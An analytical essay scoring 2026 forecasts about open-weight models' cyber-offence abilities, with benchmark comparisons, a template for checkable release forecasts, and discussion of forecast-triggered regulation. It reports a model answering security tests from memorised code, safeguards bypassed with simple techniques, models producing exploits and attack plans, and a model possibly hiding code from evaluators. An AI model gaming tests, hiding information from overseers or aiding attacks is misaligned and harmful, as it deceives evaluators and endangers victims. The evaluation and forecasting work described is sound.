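| "The Last Ones" | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Kimi K3: step 17 on average | Leading US models: step 28.5 |

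GLM-5.3 matches closed models at finding flaws but is far behind at exploiting them. Stamos said "bug finding", so CyberGym is the closest test of his forecast, and by that measure he was right.

There are reasons to doubt the result, though. GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 comes to about ten of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks in a single run, which could easily be luck. CyberGym also does little to separate the models, which makes catching up easy. All eight models in Z.ai's table score between 77 and 85 percent on it, whereas their ExploitBench scores range from 24 to 78. Even GLM-5.2, which nobody now considers a match for Fable 5, is less than seven points behind it on CyberGym.

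The models may also be remembering some of the answers. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory played a part in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version and see what changed. This wouldn't help it find an undiscovered flaw, because the copy in its memory would contain the flaw too. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory may not have given GLM-5.3 an advantage over them. But the use of memory weakens any claim that a high score means a model can find new bugs.

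*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the website LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate open-weight models' lag behind closed models by almost a factor of two. The estimate is for general ability, and nobody has shown that it holds for hacking.

Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploitation has some independent support. Japan's AI Safety Institute reached a similar conclusion in an evaluation published on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Chinese open AI 'GLM-5.3' has more than twice the attack-code ability of its predecessor"). News reports of the closed models' scores are less dependable. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* credits Mythos 5 with results that Z.ai's table lists under Fable 5.

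### The test of Kimi K3

The most detailed government comparison came in July, when Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared a few days before the model's weights were due for release.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

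The simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished in one attempt out of ten, whereas the two best closed models had finished in six and seven. The step count overstates how much of the work Kimi K3 did, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out. But one complete success may matter more to a criminal than the average, because a criminal can try again after failing.

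The simulation also had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The two institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. They had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so the comparison doesn't show how much help a criminal would get from the versions that companies sell.

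At the end of July, the evidence suggested that open-weight models hadn't caught up. A month later Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scored roughly halfway between Kimi K3 and Fable 5 on ExploitBench. A July assessment of Stamos's forecast would have been out of date before the forecast came due.

### Measuring the lag in months

In July, AISI estimated how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, rather than comparing their scores. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

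Adding the lag of four to seven months to 7 April gives a date between early August and early November for an open-weight Mythos, and Stamos's October date falls within that range. The overlap doesn't confirm his date, because the lag was measured on models from before Mythos and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever recorded. AISI wrote that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps, so the lag might not hold after them.

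In October, Mantell and Stewart of Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months. Comparing this directly with AISI's figure doesn't show whether open-weight models were falling behind, because AISI compared release dates, while Mantell and Stewart counted back from October. Their index places GLM-5.3 between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, so the lag by AISI's method would be four to six months. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

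Irregular's results suggest a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. According to Pogorelec, Irregular saw the same progression begin among closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

Anthropic and Lambert disagree about much else, but both have said that open-weight models reached the level of Mythos. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that similarly capable models "have now arrived", and Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold "by all measures". Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic needed the claim to show that its warning had come true, and Lambert needed it to argue that this had happened without much damage. Lambert's "by all measures" is also wrong, since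 GLM-5.3 is still five points below Mythos on Epoch AI's index.

Stamos deserves credit for this part of his forecast, though one correct forecast may be luck. He named a skill, and within five months an open-weight model matched leading closed models on a standard test of it. A prediction of 18 months would have been clearly wrong.

### Can every ransomware gang now do it?

The rest of Stamos's sentence applies only once open-weight models catch up. A scorer who thinks, based on ExploitBench, that they haven't should call the rest void for now, while one who accepts CyberGym as evidence that they have can look for the consequences from the end of August.

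He said that every ransomware actor "will be able to" find and use bugs. This is a claim about ability, so an autumn without attacks wouldn't refute it. Taken literally, it would be false if even one gang were too incompetent to do this, so it is fairer to ask whether an ordinary gang could.

The best evidence comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), in which Epoch AI set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker attacking Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts security repairs into its public code before the update reaches users. In offline tests, GLM-5.3 worked out the original flaw from each repair, then built a web page that stole a file from a test computer running Firefox without the update. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, in under two days each time. For the most recent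 versions, it also needed a second, unpublished flaw.

Stamos was largely right that the cost would be small. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, which a gang that extorts money from hospitals can afford. A full attempt at one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost even less, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with $85 for the closed models they matched.

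But the $1,000 excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including their early experiments and a realistic practice environment. They spent about as much on Chrome, which has far more users, and never broke in. A beginner would have to pay for similar preparation or get it from someone else, although one gang's tools can spread to others. This kind of attack also stops working once people install the update that fixes the flaw, and Firefox now issues updates weekly.

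GLM-5.3's safeguards are unlikely to stop anyone. The model refused none of Irregular's tasks, and Ament and colleagues met no refusals after describing their work as a security exercise. Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, which never worked on the protected Claude models they tested.

Gangs may not need new bugs, since they can buy access to hacked networks from brokers, and they also need ways to move money. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that AI agents run in private could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. If so, Stamos may have been right to worry about open-weight models but overestimated how much finding new bugs matters to gangs.

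The evidence shows that skilled researchers with a generous budget can do what Stamos described, against some software, but nobody has tested whether an ordinary ransomware gang can.

### Attacks that leave no traces

Stamos was probably thinking of developers' records of hosted use, since no developer has such records for a private copy of an open-weight model. If so, his claim follows from how open-weight models work, and nobody needed to wait six months to check it.

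It is less true of how people use these models in practice. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and takes up roughly 750 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so it won't run on an ordinary computer. Compressed versions are smaller, but many criminals will find it easier to rent access from a hosting company. Ament and colleagues also rented access, so their $1,000 is a price for hosted use. The hosting companies could have recorded what they typed, though police might struggle to get such records from a firm in another country. A gang may therefore be unable to get both the low price and the secrecy.

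Stamos may instead have meant that investigators would find nothing. That claim is much less plausible, since an intruder still has to connect to the victim's network and do something there, whoever or whatever found the bug. In August, according to Axios's article on GLM-5.3, the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Dream could report this only because the attackers had left traces.

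The claim is therefore almost impossible to confirm from incident reports. If investigators show that a gang used an open-weight model, the case counts against Stamos because the gang left traces, and nobody can count an attack that left none. He could still be proved right if, for example, police seized a gang's server and found a private copy of GLM-5.3 with records of attacks that no one had linked to AI. Otherwise, a scorer should leave this clause unresolved.

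### What happened in the autumn

The six months in Stamos's forecast ended two weeks before the worst of "Black October", the run of critical software flaws that Lambert discusses in his reassessment. This timing makes it easy to see the forecast as accurate.

PHP2Shell, the best known of them, doesn't fit the forecast very well. It was a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, and PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after checking the code with models from OpenAI and Google. Those models are closed, and the researchers were working as defenders. Word leaked before the fixes were ready, and several large organisations restricted their websites as a precaution. By 26 October attackers had broken into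 a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of large-scale attacks.

PHP2Shell is better evidence for something else Stamos said in April. He described an optimistic future in which AI had moved one step past human ability and there was "a huge but finite pool of flaws" to find and fix. In the pessimistic one, every new model would uncover kinds of flaws nobody had imagined. The discoveries in October showed that the pool is large. We will know whether it is finite only when the number of new discoveries falls, and that number was still rising fast when Lambert wrote at the end of the month.

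The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supplied more relevant evidence on 24 November. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and the centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

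This supports Stamos on cost and on the use of open models, and the timing fits, since the rise began just after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. It doesn't support him on bugs, because if ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks, few can have relied on flaws that were unknown until an AI model found them. The resold access shows that some attackers still preferred closed models, or at least found them worth paying for. The centre's report doesn't show how many of these attacks would have happened without open-weight models.

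### Lambert's second look

On 30 October, after several weeks of criticism, Lambert revisited his claim that an April leak of the Mythos weights would have left the world "more or less fine". He first looked for what the people he had criticised had actually said, because some readers had told him that nobody had predicted a true disaster.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software, and that "it would be chaos". Lambert considered Mowshowitz's claim more reasonable. Lambert's third example was Anthropic's statement that the fallout could be severe.

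None of the three predicted that GLM-5.3 would cripple anything. Wiblin warned about what would happen if criminals got hold of Mythos in April, before defenders had used it to repair their software. His forecast is void unless criminals did get it then, and in October Lambert was still discussing a leak of its weights as a hypothetical. Lambert answers that what matters is how people hear a warning, not its exact wording. That is a fair complaint about public communication, but a forecast has to be scored on what the forecaster said.

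His reassessment supplies a definition that his earlier article lacked. He distinguishes between technology companies having to work extra hard to keep people safe and public infrastructure "actually going down". He writes that the chaos had so far affected only those who run large digital products. He takes a report that emergency response teams were strained as a sign that the system was working. He also declines to count a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because that industry has suffered large thefts for years. He drew these distinctions after seeing what happened in October, so he can't use them to defend the earlier claim, but readers can use them to judge his future claims.

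Lambert largely stands by his view, though he says he is "nervous about it" and that he isn't a security expert. Later evidence partly supports him. He had expected an open-weight Mythos to look more like an acceleration than a "step change in risk", and the British centre's description of faster and cheaper attacks of familiar kinds is close to that. His argument from how little had changed a month or so after GLM-5.3's release was much weaker, because by the centre's account the rise in attacks had already begun, and the centre did not report it until late November.

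He also forecast that he didn't expect an open-weight Mythos in 2026. If GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold by all measures, as he wrote, then one arrived in August and his forecast was wrong. By Epoch AI's index, the forecast remains open until the end of the year, but if he relies on the index, he can no longer argue that such a model has turned out to be mostly harmless. Ament and colleagues noted in October that Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November and that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

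### The verdicts

The table gives the position on 5 December 2026. "Open" marks a forecast that events could still settle.

| Clause | Main evidence | Verdict | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham: rivals release similar models in 6 to 18 months | GPT-5.5 was level with Mythos on AISI's hardest tasks within weeks | Wrong, too slow | On Epoch AI's index a rival passed Mythos only by late October, near the six-month mark |
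| Stamos: open-weight models catch up in bug finding in about six months | GLM-5.3 led on CyberGym in August | Right | The lead is tiny, the scores are Z.ai's own, and GLM-5.3 trails badly at exploiting flaws |
| Stamos: every ransomware actor can then find and use bugs | Researchers broke into six versions of Firefox but not into Chrome | Open, no deadline | Nobody has tested what ordinary gangs can do |
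| Stamos: at minimal cost | About $1,000 for each Firefox attack | Largely right | Preparation cost over $100,000 |
| Stamos: without leaving traces | Private copies send nothing to the developer | Can't be resolved from incident reports | Renting a hosted copy may leave records |
| Anthropic: such abilities will soon spread | GPT-5.5 in April, GLM-5.3 in August | Right, but vague | "Not long" would have covered a year or more |
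| Anthropic: the fallout could be severe | A marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September | Can't be scored | "Could" fits any outcome |
| Wiblin: disaster if criminals get Mythos | Lambert was still treating a leak as hypothetical in October | Void unless it leaked | A comparable model became public only after months of repairs |
| Lambert: no open-weight Mythos in 2026 | GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch AI's index and Mythos 165 | Open until 31 December | Already wrong by his own description of GLM-5.3 |
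| Lambert: open-weight models won't cripple cyber infrastructure | Attacks were faster and cheaper but of familiar kinds | Open, no deadline | Serious attacks may not have come to light yet |

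## How to write a release forecast that can be checked

Four of the ten clauses in the Mythos case have no verdict because of how people worded them. Two lacked a deadline, one warned only of what "could" happen, and one described attacks that leave no record. Nobody expects contest rules in an interview or a newsletter. But a forecaster who wants a verdict can get one by settling eight things before the release:

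1. the release, and the alternative to it
2. the condition under which the forecast applies
3. the outcome, with a threshold
4. the data source
5. the deadline, plus a waiting period for late reports
6. the probability
7. the judge
8. what happens if the data source changes

### Filling in the template

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck works through several of these fields for an imaginary OpenAI model, GPT-7. His condition is that OpenAI offers GPT-7 through a general API before 1 June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and checking who makes them. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people worldwide by 1 June 2029. Access to GPT-7 must also be "a but-for or substantial contributing factor".

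This is far more precise than most public warnings, but Abaluck gives the safeguards only as examples. If OpenAI trained GPT-7 to refuse dangerous requests but didn't check its customers, two judges could disagree about whether the forecast applies. It would be safer to list the safeguards and state how many must be missing. The forecaster should also give a second probability for the case in which OpenAI does add them, so that one of the two forecasts can be scored whichever happens.

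The causal test has a similar gap. GPT-7 is a "but-for" cause, in the legal sense, if the incident would not have happened without it. It is a substantial factor if it helped a lot. If the attackers could have downloaded an equally good open-weight model the same week, GPT-7 might be a substantial factor but not a but-for cause. The but-for test is better suited to decisions about a release, but it requires the judge to estimate what would have happened without GPT-7. A reasonable compromise is to score the forecast on the substantial-factor test and publish a separate estimate of the difference the release makes compared with a named alternative, such as GPT-7 with safeguards, no GPT-7 at all, or a rival's model six months later.

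When the release date is unknown, a forecast with a fixed deadline covers an unknown length of time. If GPT-7 came out on 1 January 2028, attackers would have 17 months before Abaluck's deadline, but if it came out on 31 May they would have only 12. Setting the deadline at 12 months after the release avoids this. It also helps to write dates in full, because "by 2028" can mean by the start or end of that year.

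The waiting period gives the chosen source time to report attacks that happened before the deadline. The judge waits as long as that source usually takes, and attacks after the deadline don't count.

Unless the outcome would be as obvious as a million deaths, a forecast needs to name the exact document, table and column that will be used to score it, and include a rule for what happens if the publisher changes them. The FBI, for instance, has counted complaints that mention AI for only one year, and may well define them differently in a year or two. The rule could be to use the old definition for as long as the FBI reports it, then a second named source, and to void the forecast if neither exists. Without such a rule, a forecaster will be tempted to call a losing forecast void.

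She can also guard against one organisation distorting the total. If she had forecast the number of AI-related reports to NCMEC, a rule excluding any company that sent more than half of them would have removed Amazon's 1.1 million reports.

Past cases are the best starting point for choosing a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and notes that this gap has held for several years. A forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance that the next gap will be under two months should explain what has changed.

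Even with a probability attached, a forecast is hard to score if the event is vague. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 45 percent chance that AI will be among the five most important issues for voters before the 2028 US election, and an 85 percent chance that it will be at least as big a political issue as abortion by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible because abortion may not be in the top five. A named poll could settle the first, but to score the second, someone would have to decide whether "big" refers to polls, campaign spending or new laws.

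Someone other than the forecaster or the developer should judge the forecast. For disputed subjects, a panel of three works well, with one member chosen by the forecaster, one by a critic, and the third by the first two members. The panel should give its reasons in writing so that readers who disagree can see where they disagree.

### Stamos's warning as three questions

Stamos warned that once open-weight models caught up at finding bugs, every ransomware gang could find and exploit bugs cheaply and without leaving traces. Open-weight models have since caught up on at least one test, but his claim about gangs has no deadline. Here is how someone could state that claim in December 2026, with invented thresholds and probabilities. The forecast covers any open-weight model available by 1 January 2027 and compares its release with offering the same model only through a hosted service with safeguards.

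| | Capability | Use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At least 10 of 20 IT workers who have never looked for software flaws use the model to break into an up-to-date copy of a named program, in two weeks and for under $5,000 each | A ransomware gang breaks into a victim through a flaw that it found with an open-weight model and that the software's maker didn't know about | Ransomware closes US emergency departments for at least twice as many days as between July 2025 and June 2026 |
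| Data source | An offline trial by a named institute | Reports by cyber agencies, or court records, in five named countries | A university team's count from hospital notices, using one method for both years |
| Deadline | 30 June 2027 | 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2028 | 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2028 |
| Waiting period | One month | Twelve months | Six months |
| Probability | 50% | 30% if the workers succeed, 10% if they don't | 40% if such an attack comes to light, 15% if none does |
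| If the source fails | Void if nobody runs the trial | The remaining countries' records count | The team recounts both years, or the forecast is void |

The conditional probabilities link the questions. The overall chance of a reported attack is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%, and the overall chance of the harm is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%. If the forecaster instinctively puts the chance of the harm at 50%, she has to change one of these probabilities or admit that she expects the harm for some other reason.

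The answers are more informative together than separately. If the IT workers succeed but no gang is caught using the method, gangs may not need new flaws, as Saxe argued, or investigators may be unable to tell how a gang found the flaw it used. If hospitals lose twice as many days to ransomware but nobody has reported such an attack, either something else caused the increase or the attackers are hiding their methods well.

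The forecast leaves out some of the original warning. It replaces "every ransomware actor" with IT workers, who may be more skilled than some gangs and less motivated than others. It also drops "without leaving traces", because no record could show whether an attack had left none. The trial would also be expensive. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 preparing their Firefox attacks, and the question is worthless unless somebody has agreed to pay for the trial before the forecaster publishes it.

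None of the three answers would show how much harm came from publishing the weights. The institute could partly address this by giving a second group of 20 workers only hosted models with safeguards. The forecaster can only record her belief about the harm itself, for instance that the chance would have been 14 percent instead of 20 if developers had kept the weights private. Nobody can score the 14 percent, but readers can see from it that she attributes less than a third of the risk to open weights.

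### A benefit forecast

The same template works for benefits. This invented forecast is about what GLM-5.3 adds for people who defend software:

- Release and alternative: the weights of GLM-5.3, compared with those of its predecessor, GLM-5.2
- Condition: by 1 April 2027 a funder recruits 200 small open-source projects and randomly picks which half gets a security review with each model
- Outcome: within 90 days of its review, the average project in the GLM-5.3 group repairs at least 25 percent more serious flaws than the average project in the other group
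- Data source: the projects' public change records, with two outside experts confirming each flaw without knowing which model found it
- Deadline: 90 days after the last review, plus 60 days for the experts to finish
- Probability: 65 percent
- Judge: a panel of three, as above
- If the source changes: projects that close or go private drop out, and the forecast is void if fewer than 150 remain

Comparing the two models isolates what the newer release adds, and random assignment prevents the most eager projects from all choosing the newer one. The panel should publish the measured difference as well as the verdict, because the forecast would resolve as false with either a gain of 24 percent or a loss of 10 percent.

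Even a clear success would not show whether society benefited, because nobody would know how many of the repaired flaws attackers would have used. Attackers can also download GLM-5.3.

### Nine predictions about an attack that hasn't happened

In October, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) made a serious attempt at checkable forecasts in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out why. The paper, from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means. It ends with two scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen. The researchers call the predictions falsifiable.

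Nobody can score predictions about how the first attack will happen until one occurs. If governments and developers take the paper's advice and prevent the attack, those predictions can never be scored. Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the aim was to help prevent an attack, or to speed up an informed discussion after the first one so that it doesn't happen again.

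The paper's account of the mistakes that could lead to an attack is easier to check now. AISI and others already test whether developers' safeguards work and whether outsiders can remove them from open-weight models. If the safeguards fail or can be removed, that would support the paper's claims about the weaknesses, but not its claims about what terrorists will do with them.

In the interview, Casper defined a major terrorist attack as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. He and his colleagues took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI, which is sensible because officials who apply those laws will have to work out whether an incident reached the thresholds.

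This differs from the Forecasting Research Institute's question about a major AI harm event, which the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of happening by 2050. That event requires at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and it doesn't have to be terrorism. A terrorist cyberattack that cost $5 billion and hurt nobody would count only for Casper, while a faulty AI system that killed 60 people at a power station would count only for the institute. The institute reports that its forecasters most often expected the harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and put humans deliberately using AI as a weapon in a lower tier. So the 62 percent is a poor guide to how soon anyone can score the Belfer predictions.

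"AI-enabled" is harder to define. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026), one of the Belfer paper's four authors, describes interviews with former members of Boko Haram, who told her that the group began using AI years ago. It now uses AI in combat and daily operations. If Boko Haram killed 60 people in a raid after asking a chatbot to translate some messages, few would call that the first major AI-enabled attack. If a chatbot had helped choose the target and plan the route, people would disagree about whether it qualified. A judge needs a test of how much the AI contributed, like Abaluck's, and some idea of what evidence would meet it.

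The kind of weapon a forecast names also matters. Casper told Pazzanese that developers and government institutes mainly worry about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and that this much about a future attack is fairly easy to predict. Juelich reports that in November the US Government Accountability Office found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities. If the first big attack planned with AI is a bombing, it will count against Casper's remark in the interview, but the nine predictions would remain unresolved because they are about cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

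Casper also expects the model behind a very large attack to be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards. Only an attack with a well-protected closed model would prove him wrong, but many people would then say that its safeguards must have been poor because they failed. He could prevent that argument by defining "poor" in advance, for example as safeguards that AISI's testers had broken within ten hours. It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI and which model it was, especially with private copies of open-weight models, so there may have been AI-enabled attacks before the first recognised one.

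A forecaster can reduce the wait by adding a forecast of whether an attack will happen by a set date. If she gave a 15 percent chance of one before 1 January 2030, that forecast would resolve by then whether or not an attack happened. She could also apply her predictions to foiled plots that would have passed the threshold.

### What counts as a hit

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the AI industry, explains in *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* how it would grade its prediction that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The prediction counts as correct only if a specific attack leads to an urgent session of the UN Security Council or to the kind of NATO consultations that members hold when they feel threatened. Scheduled debates don't count, which rules out the Security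 Council's high-level debate on AI in September 2025.

An emergency session is a good outcome to predict in one respect, because such sessions are public and rare. The State of AI Report also describes a near miss. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Members of Congress wrote letters and agencies held briefings, but no emergency session followed. Under the stated rules the prediction missed, and the State of AI Report scores it that way, although someone who liked the prediction might call it half right.

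The template would have exposed weaknesses in the prediction. The prediction gives no probability. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and its explanation of what counts mentions events from after the prediction, so readers have to trust that the standard didn't change. The prediction also measures diplomats' reactions rather than the damage an attack does. A fake video of a president could cause an emergency session without hurting anyone, while a ruinous attack on private companies might lead only to arrests.

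The requirement for a specific cause could be hard to apply. If the Security Council met urgently about a war in which one side had also used AI agents to attack a power grid, some members would mention the agents and others wouldn't. A judge could settle this by looking only at the letter requesting the meeting.

### A precise question that missed the point

The Forecasting Research Institute's question about government restrictions on AI releases had clear wording, a judge and a range of dates. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. But the US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

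The institute was right not to count the order. If it had changed the rule afterwards, nobody could have trusted its other questions, and the forecasters had given their numbers for the question as written. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters who expected a late date argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it. The June order fits that argument well.

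But most people who read "50 percent by 2030" probably wanted to know when a government would first intervene to keep a powerful model from the public. That happened in June 2026, but it couldn't resolve the question. The forecasters who expected an early date had been watching the EU AI Act powers that took effect in August and looking for signs that Anthropic's voluntary restriction of Mythos would lead to compulsory ones. They were roughly right about what to watch, but they received no credit for it in the official record.

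The institute could have covered more outcomes by asking separately when a government would block a release, when it would suspend a model already on sale, and when it would limit a model to certain users or countries. The June order would probably have resolved the last two questions at once and left the first open. Forecasters would also have had to consider which outcome was most likely, and that may be the most useful part of such a survey.

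### Effects that nobody thought to ask about

Even a good set of questions covers only what its writers thought of. Carpenter and colleagues consider this the main limit on current risk analysis, since many of the dangers of advanced AI are "not only unobserved but unanticipated by analysts". OpenAI's 2019 list left out the flood of low-grade content, and narrower questions would have missed it too.

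The best available way to account for consequences that a forecaster's specific questions miss is to add an open category. She gives a probability that, two years after the release, a panel will decide that the model led to a serious harm or benefit that none of her questions covered. The panel should have a few written examples of what counts as serious, and it should take nominations from anyone. If she says 20 percent for each of ten releases and the panel finds such a harm or benefit after eight of them, her questions are too narrow and she is too confident that they cover the serious consequences.

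Panels are less reliable than counts. The experts who graded Kahn and Wiener's list agreed least about its vaguest items, and an open category is vague by design. Panel members will also know the outcome, which makes it tempting to say that everyone should have seen it coming. An open category is probably still worth including if it is scored separately from the specific questions.

### Gaming and embarrassment

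People try to influence a measure once something depends on it. A developer could train a model on the kinds of tasks in a benchmark, so that it scores well without becoming more useful. It could also publish fewer reports of misuse, which would reduce the number of known incidents. The essay *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* warns that it is tempting to use forecasting "essentially as propaganda", because a forecast can show everyone that everyone else is worried too.

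Several sources are harder to manipulate than one, particularly if different organisations control them. A judge can also choose at random which questions to investigate. For example, forecasters might answer 40 questions, and after the deadline the judge would draw eight by lot and investigate only those. Nobody would know in advance which measures were worth distorting, and eight cases are few enough for the judge to investigate properly.

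Developers' incentives are a bigger obstacle. A company that publishes a 10 percent chance of serious misuse gives journalists a headline and a victim's lawyers evidence that it foresaw the harm. If it publishes 0.1 percent and the harm occurs, it looks careless or dishonest. Saying only that misuse "could" happen is safer for the company than publishing either number.

Developers could reduce the embarrassment by submitting their forecasts privately to an outside body. Before each release, the developer would hand over its completed questions, and the outside body would publish them two years later with the results. To prove that nobody had edited them, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint on the day of the release. This is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a word. The outside body would have to publish every forecast it received. Otherwise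 a developer could submit one optimistic forecast and one pessimistic one, then reveal only the one that came true.

This still relies on developers taking part, and a two-year delay doesn't remove the legal risk. A government could require them to take part, or ask somebody else for the numbers. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the US government have insurers price the most severe AI risks, as they already do for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers have less reason than developers to play down a danger, though they know much less about unreleased models.

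Funders could give people another reason to produce careful forecasts. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests that they promise money in advance, such as $100 million for protective measures once an AI-enabled cyberattack causes over $1 billion in damage. They could also release the money earlier, when a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5, 50 or 75 percent. Even a funder who thinks the attack will never happen can make the promise, since she expects to keep her money. But if a forecast can release the money, the organisations that would receive it benefit from a high forecast, so the promise must state whose forecast counts and how long it has to stay above the threshold.

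### Forecasts that trigger regulation

Abaluck wants forecasts to have legal force, with regulators acting when the forecast probability of a disaster gets too high. Many proposed rules instead take effect when a model shows a dangerous ability in tests. He argues that this may be too late, or that the tests may measure the wrong thing.

An agency, or a contractor working for it, would run several forecasting systems built on advanced AI models from different sources. These "evaluators" would have access to every leading developer's code, training records and research notes. Each would independently estimate the chance of specified disasters within one, three, six and twelve months if the developer went ahead with its plans. If the combined estimate crossed a threshold, the developer would have to pause and undergo an audit by humans. It could resume once the forecast risk of doing so had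 fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in a sealed environment and release only their probabilities, while their explanations would be kept confidential for regulators. Developers that hid information could face large fines, face criminal charges or lose permission to train models. Abaluck accepts that a model being evaluated might itself hide code from an evaluator, and doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely.

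By his analysis, the best AI models now forecast about as accurately as the median member of the public, but less accurately than superforecasters. He would supplement the models' forecasts with superforecasters' estimates, and check whether access to inside information makes the models as accurate as superforecasters.

A scheme like this needs more exact questions than a forecasting tournament does. Abaluck wants them to be as exact as contracts on a commercial betting market, because a company that has to stop work will dispute every ambiguous word. Regulators also have to combine the answers into a headline figure, which he suggests could be the highest of the separate risks. With a threshold of 1 percent, ten independent disasters with a 0.9 percent chance each would not trigger a pause, although the chance of at least one of them is almost 9 percent. Adding the risks instead would count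 some of them twice, since a single attack might fit several descriptions.

Abaluck leaves the threshold for later work, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would call for immediate action. He concedes that regulators would ideally want counterfactual forecasts, which estimate how much a particular measure would lower the risk, but he settles for conditional ones because a measure's effect depends so much on its details. But suppose evaluators put the risk at 2 percent if a developer releases its model, and it would be 1.9 percent without the release because rivals have similar models. Pausing that one company would achieve almost nothing, while pausing all of them might achieve a lot, and regulators couldn't tell this from the 2 percent figure alone.

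The forecasts that matter most would be the hardest to check. If a forecast above a set threshold leads the developer to pause, the model isn't released, so the forecast is void and nobody learns whether it was justified. Only forecasts below the threshold would be checked against an outcome. Randomising some release decisions would fix this in theory, but it is hardly an option for models this dangerous.

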